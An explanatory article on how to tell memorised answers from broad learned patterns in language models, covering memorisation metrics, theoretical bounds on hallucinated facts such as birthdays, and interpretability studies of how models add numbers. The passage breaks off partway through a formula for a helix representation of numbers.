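# How broad is the pattern behind a language model's answer, and can it reveal errors?

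## What coverage, memorisation and breadth mean

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Given a question, it writes an answer piece by piece, choosing each piece using probabilities it computes from all the text so far. The answer may rest on one particular fact that the model stored during training, or on a pattern that covers many cases, including this one. Both kinds of answer look alike to a reader, so researchers have been trying to tell them apart by examining the inside of the model, partly in the hope of catching wrong answers.

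Four questions help distinguish coverage, memorisation and breadth. What is the capital of France? What is the birthday of a provincial surveyor mentioned on only one web page? What is 7 × 8? What is 48,201,937 + 36,574,288?

*Coverage* is how often, and in how many different forms, the training data contained what a question asks about. Paris and 56 have enormous coverage, while the surveyor's birthday has almost none. A question is sparsely covered if its answer, and anything closely related to it, appeared rarely or never in training. The long sum almost certainly appears nowhere in the training data, since there are 90 million eight-digit numbers and so about eight quadrillion ordered pairs of them, far more than any training text could list. But plenty of other sums do appear, and a model can learn a rule from those.

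*Breadth* is the range of inputs that the learned pattern behind an answer applies to. Only a narrow memory can give the right birthday, because no rule leads from a surveyor's name to a date. The model can still use a broad pattern, based on the familiar format of dates of birth and the decades in which surveyors of a certain period were mostly born, but the plausible date this produces will almost always be wrong. The long sum requires a broad rule because the model can't have a stored answer. The answer to 7 × 8 could come from a stored table or a procedure, and both give 56.

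Confidence is the probability that the model gives to its answer, and is separate from coverage, memorisation and breadth. A model can be more confident in a false birthday than in a true one. A *hallucination* is a fluent, plausible statement that is false, while a *confident error* is a wrong answer that the model gives with high probability and repeats when someone samples it again. Broad patterns can also produce errors. An addition rule that drops a carry is as broad as a correct one, but gets millions of sums wrong. So finding that an answer came from a narrow memory is reassuring if the question was about a birthday, but worrying if it was about a long sum.

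Models do more than recite. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the help of Anthropic's model Claude, as Mint reported in *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The open question is therefore what produced any single answer.

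### Senses of memorisation

Researchers use the word "memorisation" for several different things, and a model can show one of them without the others.

The most common test is for *extractable* passages. A researcher gives the model the opening of a training passage and checks whether the model continues it word for word. Reproducing a training passage word for word is called *recitation*. Length is counted in tokens, each a word or piece of a word. The probability of a whole continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given all the earlier ones, so it shrinks fast as the continuation gets longer. If a model gives each of 50 tokens a probability of 0.9, it produces the full run only about once in 200 attempts.

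Extraction therefore misses a good deal of what a model has stored. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, scored overlapping 50-token stretches of *The Da Vinci Code* by their probability under Meta's model Llama 3.1 70B. They counted a stretch as memorised if it was more probable than every stretch of a later book by the same author, published after the model's training data ended, with quotations from older texts removed. Memorised stretches covered 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book would come out word for word, with 95% probability, within 100,000 attempts. The least probable memorised passages might each need 3 × 10²¹ attempts, so no user will ever see them, even though they have affected the model.

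*Counterfactual* memorisation drops the prompt-and-continue test and compares models. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define it for a training document x as a difference:

mem(x) = (average accuracy on x of models trained with x) − (average accuracy on x of models trained without x)

Accuracy here is the share of tokens in x that the model predicts correctly. To estimate memorisation, the researchers trained 400 small models on each of three text collections, each model on a random quarter of about two million documents. Each document was therefore in the training data of roughly 100 models and missing from roughly 300. A report printed entirely in capital letters scored 0.65, and a news story about a suspended Texas student scored 0.28. A notice about new stock options, one of a long series in which little but the company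 and the figures changed, scored 0.04. Removing one such notice from the training data makes hardly any difference, since the others contain nearly the same text. Very difficult documents also scored low, because even the models trained on them had failed to learn them.

By this measure, the capital of France would score close to zero, because thousands of pages name Paris and deleting one changes nothing. The surveyor's birthday would score high, if the model learned it at all. Counterfactual memorisation therefore identifies knowledge that depends on a single document, but it doesn't detect well-covered facts that a model has obviously stored. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a stricter variant, *contextual* memorisation, which counts only how far a model's recall of a string exceeds the best recall possible from learning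 the language without that string. Its score never exceeds the counterfactual one. Extraction tests use a fixed, hand-picked threshold, so the three methods can give different results for the same string.

For question answering, another sense of memorisation matters more than any of these. *FictionalQA* (2025), a dataset for studying how models pick up knowledge, separates verbatim memorisation from factual memorisation, in which the content of an output matches a training text but the wording is completely different. It tests whether a model can answer questions about facts that appeared in its training data only inside documents. This is *factual recall*, which means producing a stored fact, in any wording and without a source in the prompt. A model that answers "Paris" is recalling a fact, even if it cannot recite any page that stated it.

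### Reproducing a sentence without having memorised it

Suppose a training document contains the words "The murder was committed by John Doe", and a model, given the first five words, supplies the name. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, use this example to show what an extraction test gets wrong. "John Doe" is a stock placeholder, and the model might have produced it had the document never existed. Bayes' rule makes the point exact. Write p for the opening and s for the continuation:

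P(s | p) = P(s) × P(p | s) / P(p)

The left side can be large because s is common everywhere, which makes P(s) large, or because s and p tend to occur together, which makes the remaining ratio large. Only a large ratio is evidence that the model stored this sentence.

Tiwari and colleagues therefore divide P(s | p) by P(s), and estimate P(s) by giving the model 5,000 random openings from its training data and averaging the probability of s after each. In the largest models they tried, between 55% and 90% of the sequences that the usual extraction test labels memorised fail this stricter test. The exact share depends on a cut-off, which they set by looking at text known to be easy to predict and which doesn't guarantee any particular rate of false alarms. They also compared their ratio with counterfactual memorisation on 50 sequences in a small model and found a correlation of 0.71, which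 is good enough for ranking sequences but rather loose for judging any one of them. The model may still have stored information about a sequence that fails the test. For example, it must have learned a famous politician's name from somewhere, even if the test rules out a special tie between that name and that one opening.

Cooper and colleagues give a similar warning, using text that the model cannot have seen. They gave OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public, the first 50 tokens of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training set and of 5,000 more from entries dated after the set was closed. It completed the next ten tokens exactly for 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the new ones, and the matches on new passages cannot come from memory. With 50 tokens to complete, the rates fell to 0.74% and 0.04%, and the only match among the new passages turned out to be older text that had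 been included by mistake. An exact match is therefore weak evidence of memorisation when it is short and strong evidence when it is long.

Researchers disagree about how far this goes. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, identified the passages that each could complete word for word, deleted them from the training data and trained again from scratch. The new models still completed up to 40% of the deleted passages. When the researchers also deleted any text that shared as few as five consecutive tokens with a target passage, the new models completed about 1%. Cooper and colleagues object that such work treats passages as absent from the training data when near-copies are still there, and that it gives no reason to distrust a properly calibrated extraction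 test.

The objection is fair. For every surviving passage that Liu and colleagues looked up, they found a near-duplicate that the filter had missed. The passages that survived the harshest filter included more continuations of simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. Both sides accept that a model can complete a predictable sequence by following the pattern, and they disagree mostly about what it means for a text to have been "in" the training data. Coverage has to include close variants because a count of exact copies would have been zero for those near-duplicated passages.

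### The parts of a model

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, often several dozen. *Activations* are the numbers a particular input produces along the way. *Weights* are the numbers fixed by training, and they are the same for every input. A typical layer has two parts. *Attention heads* carry information between positions in the text, so the position where the answer must appear can use the word "France" from earlier in the question. The *MLP layer* (for multilayer perceptron) then works on each position separately, and many researchers look there for stored facts.

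The *loss* measures how badly the model predicted the token that actually came next. It is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. If the token was "Paris" and the model gave it a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1; if the probability was 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. The *gradient* lists how steeply the loss would rise or fall if each weight changed slightly, and training repeatedly shifts the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. *Curvature* is how fast that slope changes as the weights move; high curvature is called sharp and low curvature is called flat.

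An *internal signal* is anything that a researcher computes from a model's activations, weights or gradients and could not get from the text alone. One such signal, the pattern of attention between tokens, bears on memorisation. *Guess or Recall?*, by Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier, trained small image-recognition networks on these patterns to sort passages into three classes. Two contained passages that the Pythia models could complete word for word, either "guessed", because the ending largely followed from the beginning, or "recalled". The third contained passages the models could not complete. On F1, a score that penalises both misses and false alarms, the worst of the three classes reached 89.0%, compared with 64.7% for an older scheme with four classes. Guessed passages showed up in the lower layers, and recalled ones in short-range links between neighbouring tokens in higher layers. Some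 of this accuracy may come from detecting repetition, which leaves diagonal lines in the attention pattern and is part of how the paper defines a guess. Still, the result is evidence that two ways of producing a word-for-word match can look different inside the model.

A *feature* is a direction or unit in the activations that responds to one recognisable property of the input, such as a mention of France. Single units often respond to several things, so researchers train a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few features from a very large dictionary. An *attribution graph* maps which features influenced which others as the model answered one prompt. The graph for 7 × 8 might run from features for the two digits and the multiplication sign to a feature that raises the probability of "56".

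Probes and steering are two simpler tools. A *probe* is a small classifier trained on the model's activations to predict something, such as whether the answer will be correct. If a probe predicts well, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it. *Steering* tests whether the model does use it. The researcher shifts the activations either way along some direction while the model runs, and checks whether the answer changes.

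### Three ways to measure breadth

With these tools "breadth" can become a number, in at least three ways.

One way to measure breadth is to count the training examples that support the answer. The definition by Zhang and colleagues does this most directly, by comparing models trained with and without a document. Support is broad if many documents each contribute a little, and narrow if removing one ruins the answer. This method takes hundreds of training runs, which is feasible for a model of 112 million parameters but not for a large one, so in practice researchers need approximations.

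Another is to count the inputs that the responsible component serves. After finding a feature or group of weights that produces "56", a researcher can run the model on a large sample of other text and see where else that component matters. If it matters only for 7 × 8 and 8 × 7, it resembles an entry in a table, but if it matters for every product that ends in 6, it is part of something wider. The count is difficult because an answer passes through many components. In the case of France, one may handle requests for any capital while another only links France to Paris, so the same answer is broad in one part and narrow in another. Tiwari and colleagues' average over 5,000 openings is a related measure that is easier to compute. It uses the model's outputs to measure how readily the same continuation follows all sorts of prompts, without identifying the component involved.

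The last is to see how reliably the answer stays correct after small changes to the question (a new wording, one digit altered) or to the model's weights. The correct answer may itself change, as it should when a digit of the long sum is altered.

The three measures sometimes disagree. Tiwari and colleagues tested 1,000 passages from a public challenge set in which every passage appears exactly once in the training data. A count of exact copies therefore places them all at the narrow end. Yet their method classed the endings of around 40% as common, which one would expect if those endings were stock phrases.

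A sharper conflict comes from image generators, where robustness and flatness can give opposite answers about breadth. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (Pham, 2026) studied *diffusion models*, which turn random noise into a picture step by step. It measured how large a region of starting points leads to the same picture, and how steeply the model's energy (low where it considers a picture likely) curves around that picture. Memorised pictures had larger regions than newly generated ones, but also sharper curvature. They therefore look broad if breadth means how much disturbance a picture survives, and narrow if it means flatness. Pham's account of the energy surface suggests why. A memorised picture sits at the bottom of an isolated pit, so it returns to the same place after a nudge. New pictures lie along a flat valley floor, where a nudge leads to a neighbouring picture.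 This curvature concerns changes to the picture, not to the model's weights, so the result can't be assumed to hold for language models.

Any measure's value as an error detector depends on whether it ranks wrong answers above right ones. The standard metric is *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a detector gives a random wrong answer a higher score than a random right one. Suppose a detector scores two wrong answers 0.9 and 0.4, and three right answers 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The wrong answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a wrong and a right answer, all except 0.4 and 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector 1.

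A score well below 0.5 means that the signal is informative but its direction is reversed, which could well happen with breadth. A detector that treats narrow answers as suspect might score 0.9 on long sums and 0.1 on birthdays. On a mixture of the two, it could score near 0.5 and appear uninformative.

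## Birthdays and other facts that follow no pattern

A broad pattern can supply only a plausible date for a birthday like the surveyor's. It may narrow down the year, but it doesn't indicate the day and month, so a guess at those has roughly one chance in 365 of being right.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the paper's first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The correct date is in autumn.

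### Judging a date and producing one

To explain such errors, Kalai and colleagues start from a yes-or-no task: is this response valid? Their test consists half of true responses, drawn as they occur in the training text, and half of errors picked at random. Any language model can act as the judge. It accepts a response if it gives that response a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible wrong responses (364 for a birthday), and otherwise rejects it. The theorem links the judge's mistakes to the model's own output:

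err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, err_iiv is its error rate on the is-it-valid test, and |V| is the number of valid responses. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the share of the model's output that lies above the cut-off and the share of true text that does.

The proof considers the two ways the judge can fail. If it accepts a wrong response, the model must give that response a probability above 1/|E|. The same response makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, so the model generates it at least twice as often as the test contains it. If the judge rejects true responses that make up some share of real text, a calibrated model must assign about the same share of its total probability to responses below the 1/|E| cut-off. Few of those responses are true, and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so nearly all the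 remaining probability below the cut-off goes to errors.

The theorem's bound is nearly exact for a birthday the model has never seen. Suppose the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just under the cut-off of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date, including the right one, and gets exactly half of the test wrong. Nothing is above the cut-off, so δ is zero. If we ignore "I don't know" as a response, the theorem implies an error rate of at least 99.725%, and the actual rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

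### Facts that appear once

The next step is to estimate how many birthdays the model has never seen. Alan Turing's estimator of "missing mass" does this from the training data alone: the share of observations that occur exactly once in a sample estimates the probability that the next observation will be new. If a fifth of the birthday statements in a training set concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else in it, about a fifth of further statements will concern people who are missing from it altogether. With sr for that share and N for the number of training examples, Kalai and colleagues prove that, with at least 99% probability,

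err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

In summary, they say that if 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, a model trained only to predict text should get at least 20% of them wrong. The correction terms can lower that figure a lot. For a calibrated model, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 8% with a million training examples and 18% with a hundred million. They also give an algorithm whose error rate is barely above the share of facts that appear once, so the bound can't be much higher.

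The errors that the theorem bounds fall on people who are missing from the training data. The once-mentioned facts serve only to estimate how many such people there are, so a model could store every one of those facts perfectly and still satisfy the bound.

The proof assumes that each question has one correct answer in one format, chosen uniformly at random and independently of every other answer. It also assumes that the training data contain no errors and that the questions come from the same distribution as the data. Dropping either of these last two assumptions would probably make errors more frequent, whereas giving up calibration can make them less frequent. Ordinary training on text pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large δ could lower its loss by scaling some of its probabilities up or down. But a program that looks up answers in a fixed list and otherwise replies "I don't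 know" never hallucinates, although it is a badly calibrated model of text. Kalai and colleagues therefore call hallucination inevitable only for base models, which have had no training beyond text prediction. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, also says that a model can abstain.

Simulations support the link between hallucination and calibration. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) found that hallucination rose roughly linearly with the share of facts that appeared once in the training data. When they gave extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the data, miscalibration rose and hallucination fell by half in some cases.

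The bound explains invented references less well. Kalai and Vempala (2023), who proved its first version in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, observed that most books and articles are mentioned in several places. The bound therefore doesn't predict errors in references, yet models are notorious for making them up. In a later version of the theory, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) suggest that a neural network stores titles less well than a database would, so a model may not retain a title even when its training data covers it well.

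### Storing facts in a limited memory

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2020) gives the classic reason for memorising rare facts. Real data has a long tail of small groups of similar cases, and many of these groups contribute only one training example. If nothing in the other groups predicts that example's label, a learner that doesn't memorise it will get the next member of the group wrong. With enough such groups, near-optimal accuracy can require memorising the labels of these single examples. A birthday is an extreme case because the group is one person, and the next member is the next question about that person.

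Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, study what happens when a model has too little memory to store all such facts. They treat the problem as *membership testing*. In a huge universe of plausible claims ("the surveyor's birthday is 3 May", "the surveyor's birthday is 4 May" and so on), a small random subset is true. Every other claim counts as false, which is the *closed-world assumption*. The model sees every true claim in training. Given any claim afterwards, it returns a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the claim is to be true. This setting removes the difficulty that Kalai and colleagues study, because the model has seen every fact and may reject any claim, so only the shortage of memory remains.

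A similar problem occurs in Bloom filters, compact data structures that record a set without storing its members in full. Such a filter keeps something like a short fingerprint of each member. Every member matches, but an outsider occasionally matches by accident. With 10 bits per member, about one outsider in 1,024 matches at best.

Guo and Li prove that a model short of memory should behave in much the same way. They score it by logarithmic loss, the kind language models are trained on, and let true claims become vanishingly rare. The unique best solution then gives all true claims the same high score. Most false claims score zero, but a fraction q of them score as high as the true ones. This takes log₂(1/q) bits of memory per fact. A claim that matches nothing in memory is certainly false, so it should score zero. If a false claim does match, the model can't distinguish it from a fact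 and has to give it the same score.

In this setting, even a better model can't forget some facts and avoid errors on the rest. To accept just a few true claims and never a false one, its memory must distinguish them from all other possible claims. As the number of possible claims grows without limit, so does the memory needed per fact.

Guo and Li tested this by training small transformers (the standard type of language model), with 8,767 to 33,085 parameters, to tell 15,145 random 15-letter strings from all others. Some of the other strings did score as high as the memorised ones, and the middle-sized network's score distributions required only about 12% more information than the theoretical minimum for its error rates. Putting more weight on recognising the true strings made the networks accept more false ones.

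A second experiment, which bears more directly on breadth, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained language model, on 10,000 facts using either random 13-digit numbers or real ISBNs, which identify books. ISBNs have some structure because publishers have their own prefixes, and the false ISBNs in the test followed the same prefix statistics. All the runs came within 14–22% of the theoretical minimum, with no visible advantage for the ISBNs. Pretraining made learning faster but didn't improve the eventual trade-off. A broad pattern can rule out a number that looks nothing like an ISBN, or a birthday on 31 February, but it doesn't help with false claims that fit the pattern as well as true ones do.

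### How many wrong dates get through

Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, derive a bound for any cut-off that someone might place on the model's scores. If the model accepts a share α of the true claims, then the share β of false claims that it also accepts satisfies

β ≥ exp(−(R + h(α))/α)

R is the amount of information per fact that the scores retain about which claims are true. It is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. The binary entropy h(α) = −α ln α − (1 − α) ln(1 − α) is zero when α is 0 or 1 and highest, at 0.69, when α is 0.5.

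The derivation uses the fact that a cut-off can discard information but never add any. After the cut-off, true and false claims differ only in how often the model accepts them, at rate α for true claims and β for false ones. The information in that difference is −h(α) − α ln β − (1 − α) ln(1 − β), which cannot exceed R. The last term is never negative, so dropping it preserves the inequality, which can then be solved for β.

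Suppose a model accepts every true birthday, so that α = 1 and the bound becomes β ≥ e^(−R). If R = 2, the false-positive rate is at least 0.135, which means the model accepts at least about 49 of the 364 wrong dates. If R = ln 365, about 5.9 nats, the rate is at least 1/365, or about one wrong date.

These figures are only illustrative, because the bound holds in the limit where facts are extremely sparse, and one date in 365 is not that sparse. Xu and colleagues also give a formula for finite densities, which yields 48 wrong dates in the first case and none in the second. In the first case, two nats cut the list of candidates by a factor of e², or about 7.4, which leaves about 49 of the 365 dates, one of them correct. In the second, 5.9 nats are just enough to pick out one date.

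Accepting fewer true dates lowers the bound sharply. At R = 2 and α = 0.5, it drops to 0.0046, or fewer than two wrong dates. But raising the cut-off on an existing model won't necessarily achieve this. In the solution that Guo and Li found to be optimal for the logarithmic loss, the true date and its false rivals have identical scores, so a stricter cut-off rejects all of them together. To do better on the same budget, training would have to make the memory store some facts more precisely and drop others.

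### Rules and facts in one budget

Real knowledge isn't all birthdays. If Alice's father is Bob and Bob's mother is Carol, then Carol is Alice's grandmother, and a model that has learned the rule needn't store the third fact. Xu and colleagues divide the information that a trained model retains about its training data into three parts that add up exactly:

retained information = rules + atomic facts + excess memorisation

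*Atomic facts* are facts that cannot be derived from a rule, such as who Alice's father is. *Excess memorisation* is what a model stores about which facts happened to be in its training set, beyond the facts themselves. A model could lose this information without harm, because it adds nothing to the model's knowledge of the world. If the model lost the atomic facts, it could no longer give the surveyor's birthday, however well it had learned the rules.

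If a model can store only a limited amount of information, whatever it uses for rules is unavailable for facts. For example, a model with 3,000 nats, 1,000 atomic facts to store and no rules to learn would have 3 nats per fact. If it accepts every true claim, it must then accept at least 5% of the false ones. If rules take up 1,000 nats, 2 nats per fact remain and the minimum rises to 13.5%. Guo and Li expect rules to take priority in practice, since a pattern that occurs everywhere lowers the training loss more than a date that occurs once. They cite an experiment by Pan and colleagues on synthetic biographies, in which a model of about 253 million parameters reached about 40% accuracy on people who appeared four times in training. A model of 7.2 million parameters got almost all of them wrong, though its profiles were perfectly grammatical.

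Xu and colleagues looked for the competition in transformers of 0.66 to 18.4 million parameters, trained from scratch on three-part facts (a person, a relation and another person, all represented by arbitrary symbols). In one experiment, the training set always contained the same 24,704 atomic facts and the same number of facts that followed from rules, but the number of different rules was 16, 256 or 6,400. They set the cut-off low enough to accept every true fact and counted the false atomic claims that it also accepted. At a given model size, 6,400 rules generally led to more false claims than 16 or 256. In another experiment, they varied the proportion of rule-derived facts. Small and medium-sized models mostly did best with an intermediate proportion, while larger ones handled a wide range.

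The results agree with the theory, but the measure is crude. The cut-off depends on whichever true fact has the lowest score, and that may be a rule-derived fact. If a model learned one of the 6,400 rules badly, the cut-off would fall and let in many false atomic claims, even if the model remembered atomic facts as well as before. The experiments didn't measure the three kinds of information directly, so they can't rule this out. Larger models ease the problem, as one would expect under either explanation.

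### Detecting that a fact is missing

These theories describe two ways a model can get a birthday wrong. If the date was never in the training data, a calibrated model spreads its probability over many dates, so low confidence reveals that the answer is a guess. If the model has kept only part of the fact, it has lost the information that distinguishes the true claim from some false ones. It gives them all the same score, so no cut-off can separate them.

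The AUROC can be high even when the second failure occurs. In the example with R = 2, the true date scores above 86.5% of false dates and ties with the rest. With each tie counted as half, as is usual, the AUROC is 0.93. But someone who accepted every high-scoring date would accept 48 or 49 wrong dates for each correct one.

Still, a model that has lost the date may be able to detect that it has. Guo and Li score each claim on its own, so 49 dates can all look likely at once. When a user asks for the birthday, the dates have to share a total probability of 1. If 49 of them are tied, each gets about 2%, and a second attempt will probably give a different date, as it did with DeepSeek-V3. Models can also recognise an unfamiliar name to some extent, which doesn't require knowing the right date.

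Kalai and colleagues tested the simplest form of this idea in 2026, on 4,326 short factual questions. A model answered each question twice and abstained if it judged that its two answers disagreed. For GPT-5, wrong answers fell from about 44% of all questions to 14%, and correct answers from 49% to 42%. Claude Opus 4.5's wrong answers fell less, from about 30% to 20%. So many of these models' errors were guesses that they could have detected themselves but made anyway. Kalai and colleagues attribute much of this guessing to tests that give no credit for "I don't know". On the same questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly everything and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time, yet it scored slightly higher for accuracy than GPT-5-mini.

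The theorems assume a closed world and uniformly random facts, which limits how far they apply to such questions. Outside the closed world, a claim that was missing from the training data may well be true, and Guo and Li don't account for the true claims lost by rejecting everything unfamiliar. Many real facts are also partly predictable. A model that doesn't know where a Portuguese poet died might reasonably guess Lisbon, and would guess it again if asked twice. Uniformly random facts have no such likely guess, so the theory of birthdays explains little about the wrong answers that survived the agreement check.

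## How language models add numbers

A sum follows from a rule, and anyone with a calculator can check it. Suppose a model answers 36 + 59 without writing out any steps. It might have stored the answer in a table. There are only 10,000 ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 99, so a model with billions of weights has ample room for all their sums. It might instead have learned a general algorithm that works for numbers of any length, like the column addition taught in school. Or it might have learned many partial rules that each narrow down the answer. For example, an even number plus an odd number is odd, and two numbers near 50 add up to roughly 100. These two rules aren't enough to determine the answer, but combining them with enough others could rule out every number except 95.

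These accounts differ in breadth, since a table entry covers one sum, a partial rule covers hundreds or thousands, and the algorithm covers them all. They also predict different errors. A model with only a table should fail on sums that weren't in its training data. A model with a faulty algorithm should fail systematically, for instance whenever a sum requires carrying. A model with partial rules should produce near misses that satisfy most of the rules but break one.

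Small networks can learn something close to an algorithm for addition. In *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) studied a one-layer transformer trained only on addition. They found that it processed the digits in parallel streams, using different procedures for different positions, but that its loss was high on one rare type of sum. Sums are only a small part of the text used to train a general-purpose model, so it may well learn something else.

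### Two paths to 95

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024, adds 36 and 59. They trained a substitute with 30 million features for the model's MLP layers and drew an attribution graph of the features that led to the answer.

One path in the graph estimates the size of the sum. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. Another path computes the last digit exactly. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a feature for that pair of endings, which leads to one for sums ending in 5. Combining the two paths gives 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5. The estimate can be rough, because any estimate from 91 to 99 would have given the same result.

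The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" works like an entry in a small addition table. The model needs such entries because it can't go straight from the two numbers to "the sum ends in 5". A feature switches on when its total input exceeds a threshold, and in a single step that total is just a contribution from the first number plus a contribution from the second. Suppose a feature for sums of 5 switches on for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3. The combined input for these two sums equals the combined input for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because the same four contributions are involved. So if 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 both exceed the threshold, at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 must exceed it too, and the feature will also respond to a sum of 4 or 6. The model can avoid this by first recognising particular pairs of digits and then combining the pairs that give the same result.

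Experiments on Claude support the division into two paths. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, Claude answered 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit matched that of 9 + 9. But when they suppressed the final 9, Claude answered 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest, so the match in the first experiment may be partly a coincidence.

When asked how it got 95, Claude said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, as taught in school. Lindsey and colleagues traced the answer in that conversation too, and found the same features as before. They suggest that a model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training data, but learns to do arithmetic through changes to its weights that no text describes. A model's account of its method is therefore poor evidence of how broad the method is.

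### A small table with many uses

Among the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, the feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9 applies to 200, or 2%. The feature for sums ending in 5 applies to 1,000, and a feature for sums of exactly 95 applies to 96. As with the capital of France, the pattern behind a single answer has both narrow and broad parts.

The feature for 6 and 9 is active in much more than plain sums. Lindsey and colleagues searched ordinary text and found it active in a table of astronomical measurements and in academic citations. In the table, a period started at minute 6 and earlier periods had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the next number was 45. One citation was to the journal *Polymer*, which published volume 36 in 1995, 36 years after 1959, the year before the journal was founded. To predict the last digit of the year, the model combined the 6 of the volume number with the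 9 of 1959, a year that appears nowhere in the citation.

To check that the feature contributed to the date, the researchers replaced it with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9". The predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected, because 9 + 9 ends in 8. The same kind of feature can also supply an intermediate result. Claude correctly produced 27 when given a line of code that tests the value of (4 + 5) × 3. The features for 4 + 5 favoured 9 as the answer, but features that detect an unfinished expression redirected that result into the multiplication.

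The table entry stores one small fact that many different tasks use. It would count as narrow if measured over two-digit sums, but fairly broad if measured over all text. This makes it harder to see a stored table as the opposite of a general skill, although arithmetic does suffer when researchers remove weights that few inputs use. Researchers have not yet explained how the model recognises that a citation calls for addition, or how it finds the right numbers to add.

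### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) proposed the account based on partial rules in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They called the mechanism a "bag of heuristics", a collection of simple rules that work in no particular order. They studied four models (Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J) on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Every number was small enough to be a single token, so the models had to produce the whole answer in one step.

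To find the parts responsible, the researchers used *activation patching*, which transplants activations from one run of a model into another. They ran the model on a prompt such as "21 + 17 =" and recorded its activations. Then they ran it on "226 − 68 =", but replaced the activation of one attention head or MLP layer with the recorded one. If the probability of 158 fell and that of 38 rose, that component mattered. The components with large effects form a *circuit*, the part of the model that does the task. In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the final position, where the MLP layers in the second half of the model compute the answer. Addition needs six of these heads and multiplication needs 20.

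The researchers then replaced everything outside the circuit with average activations. Across the four operations, the circuit alone preserved 96% of the model's performance. This figure compares the scores that the model gives to the correct answer, before it converts scores to probabilities, rather than the share of answers it gets right. It covers only problems that the full model had already got right.

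Within the later MLP layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for most of the performance. Nikankin and colleagues plotted when each one was active, and recognised several types of rule:

- Range rules respond when a number or the result lies in some interval. One neuron was active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180.
- Modulo rules respond to remainders, for example when the first number is even.
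- Pattern rules respond to particular digits, such as a 1 in the hundreds place and a 2 in the units place.
- Other rules respond when the two numbers are equal or, in division, when the result belongs to a small set.

An automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 important neurons for each operation to at least one rule. The standard for a match was fairly loose. If a rule covered 1,000 sums, only 600 of them had to be among the neuron's 1,000 strongest cases.

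Removing neurons showed that the models rely on these rules to add. When the researchers silenced all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the problems it covered fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and accuracy on other problems fell less. Most answers stayed correct because other rules still supported them. Silencing neurons from several rules that applied to the same problem reduced accuracy much further. In Pythia-6.9B, silencing 25 such neurons per layer brought it close to zero. Saved copies of Pythia from earlier in training already relied on such rules, and the researchers found no sign that the model had first used a table and later replaced it.

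To study how the bag of heuristics fails, Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that Llama3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. The wrong ones had more neurons with applicable rules on average, although the researchers had expected them to have too few. However, those neurons' combined push towards the correct answer was slightly weaker. At least in this small sample, counting the rules behind an answer would therefore be a misleading way to detect errors. The strength of the push looks more useful, but the researchers measured it towards the correct answer, which someone looking for errors wouldn't know in advance.

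### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) began by examining how models represent numbers. They tested three models on the same 10,000 sums of numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J answered 80.5% correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%.

In all three models, the activations for a number a fit a pattern made from a straight line and four circles:

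helix(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

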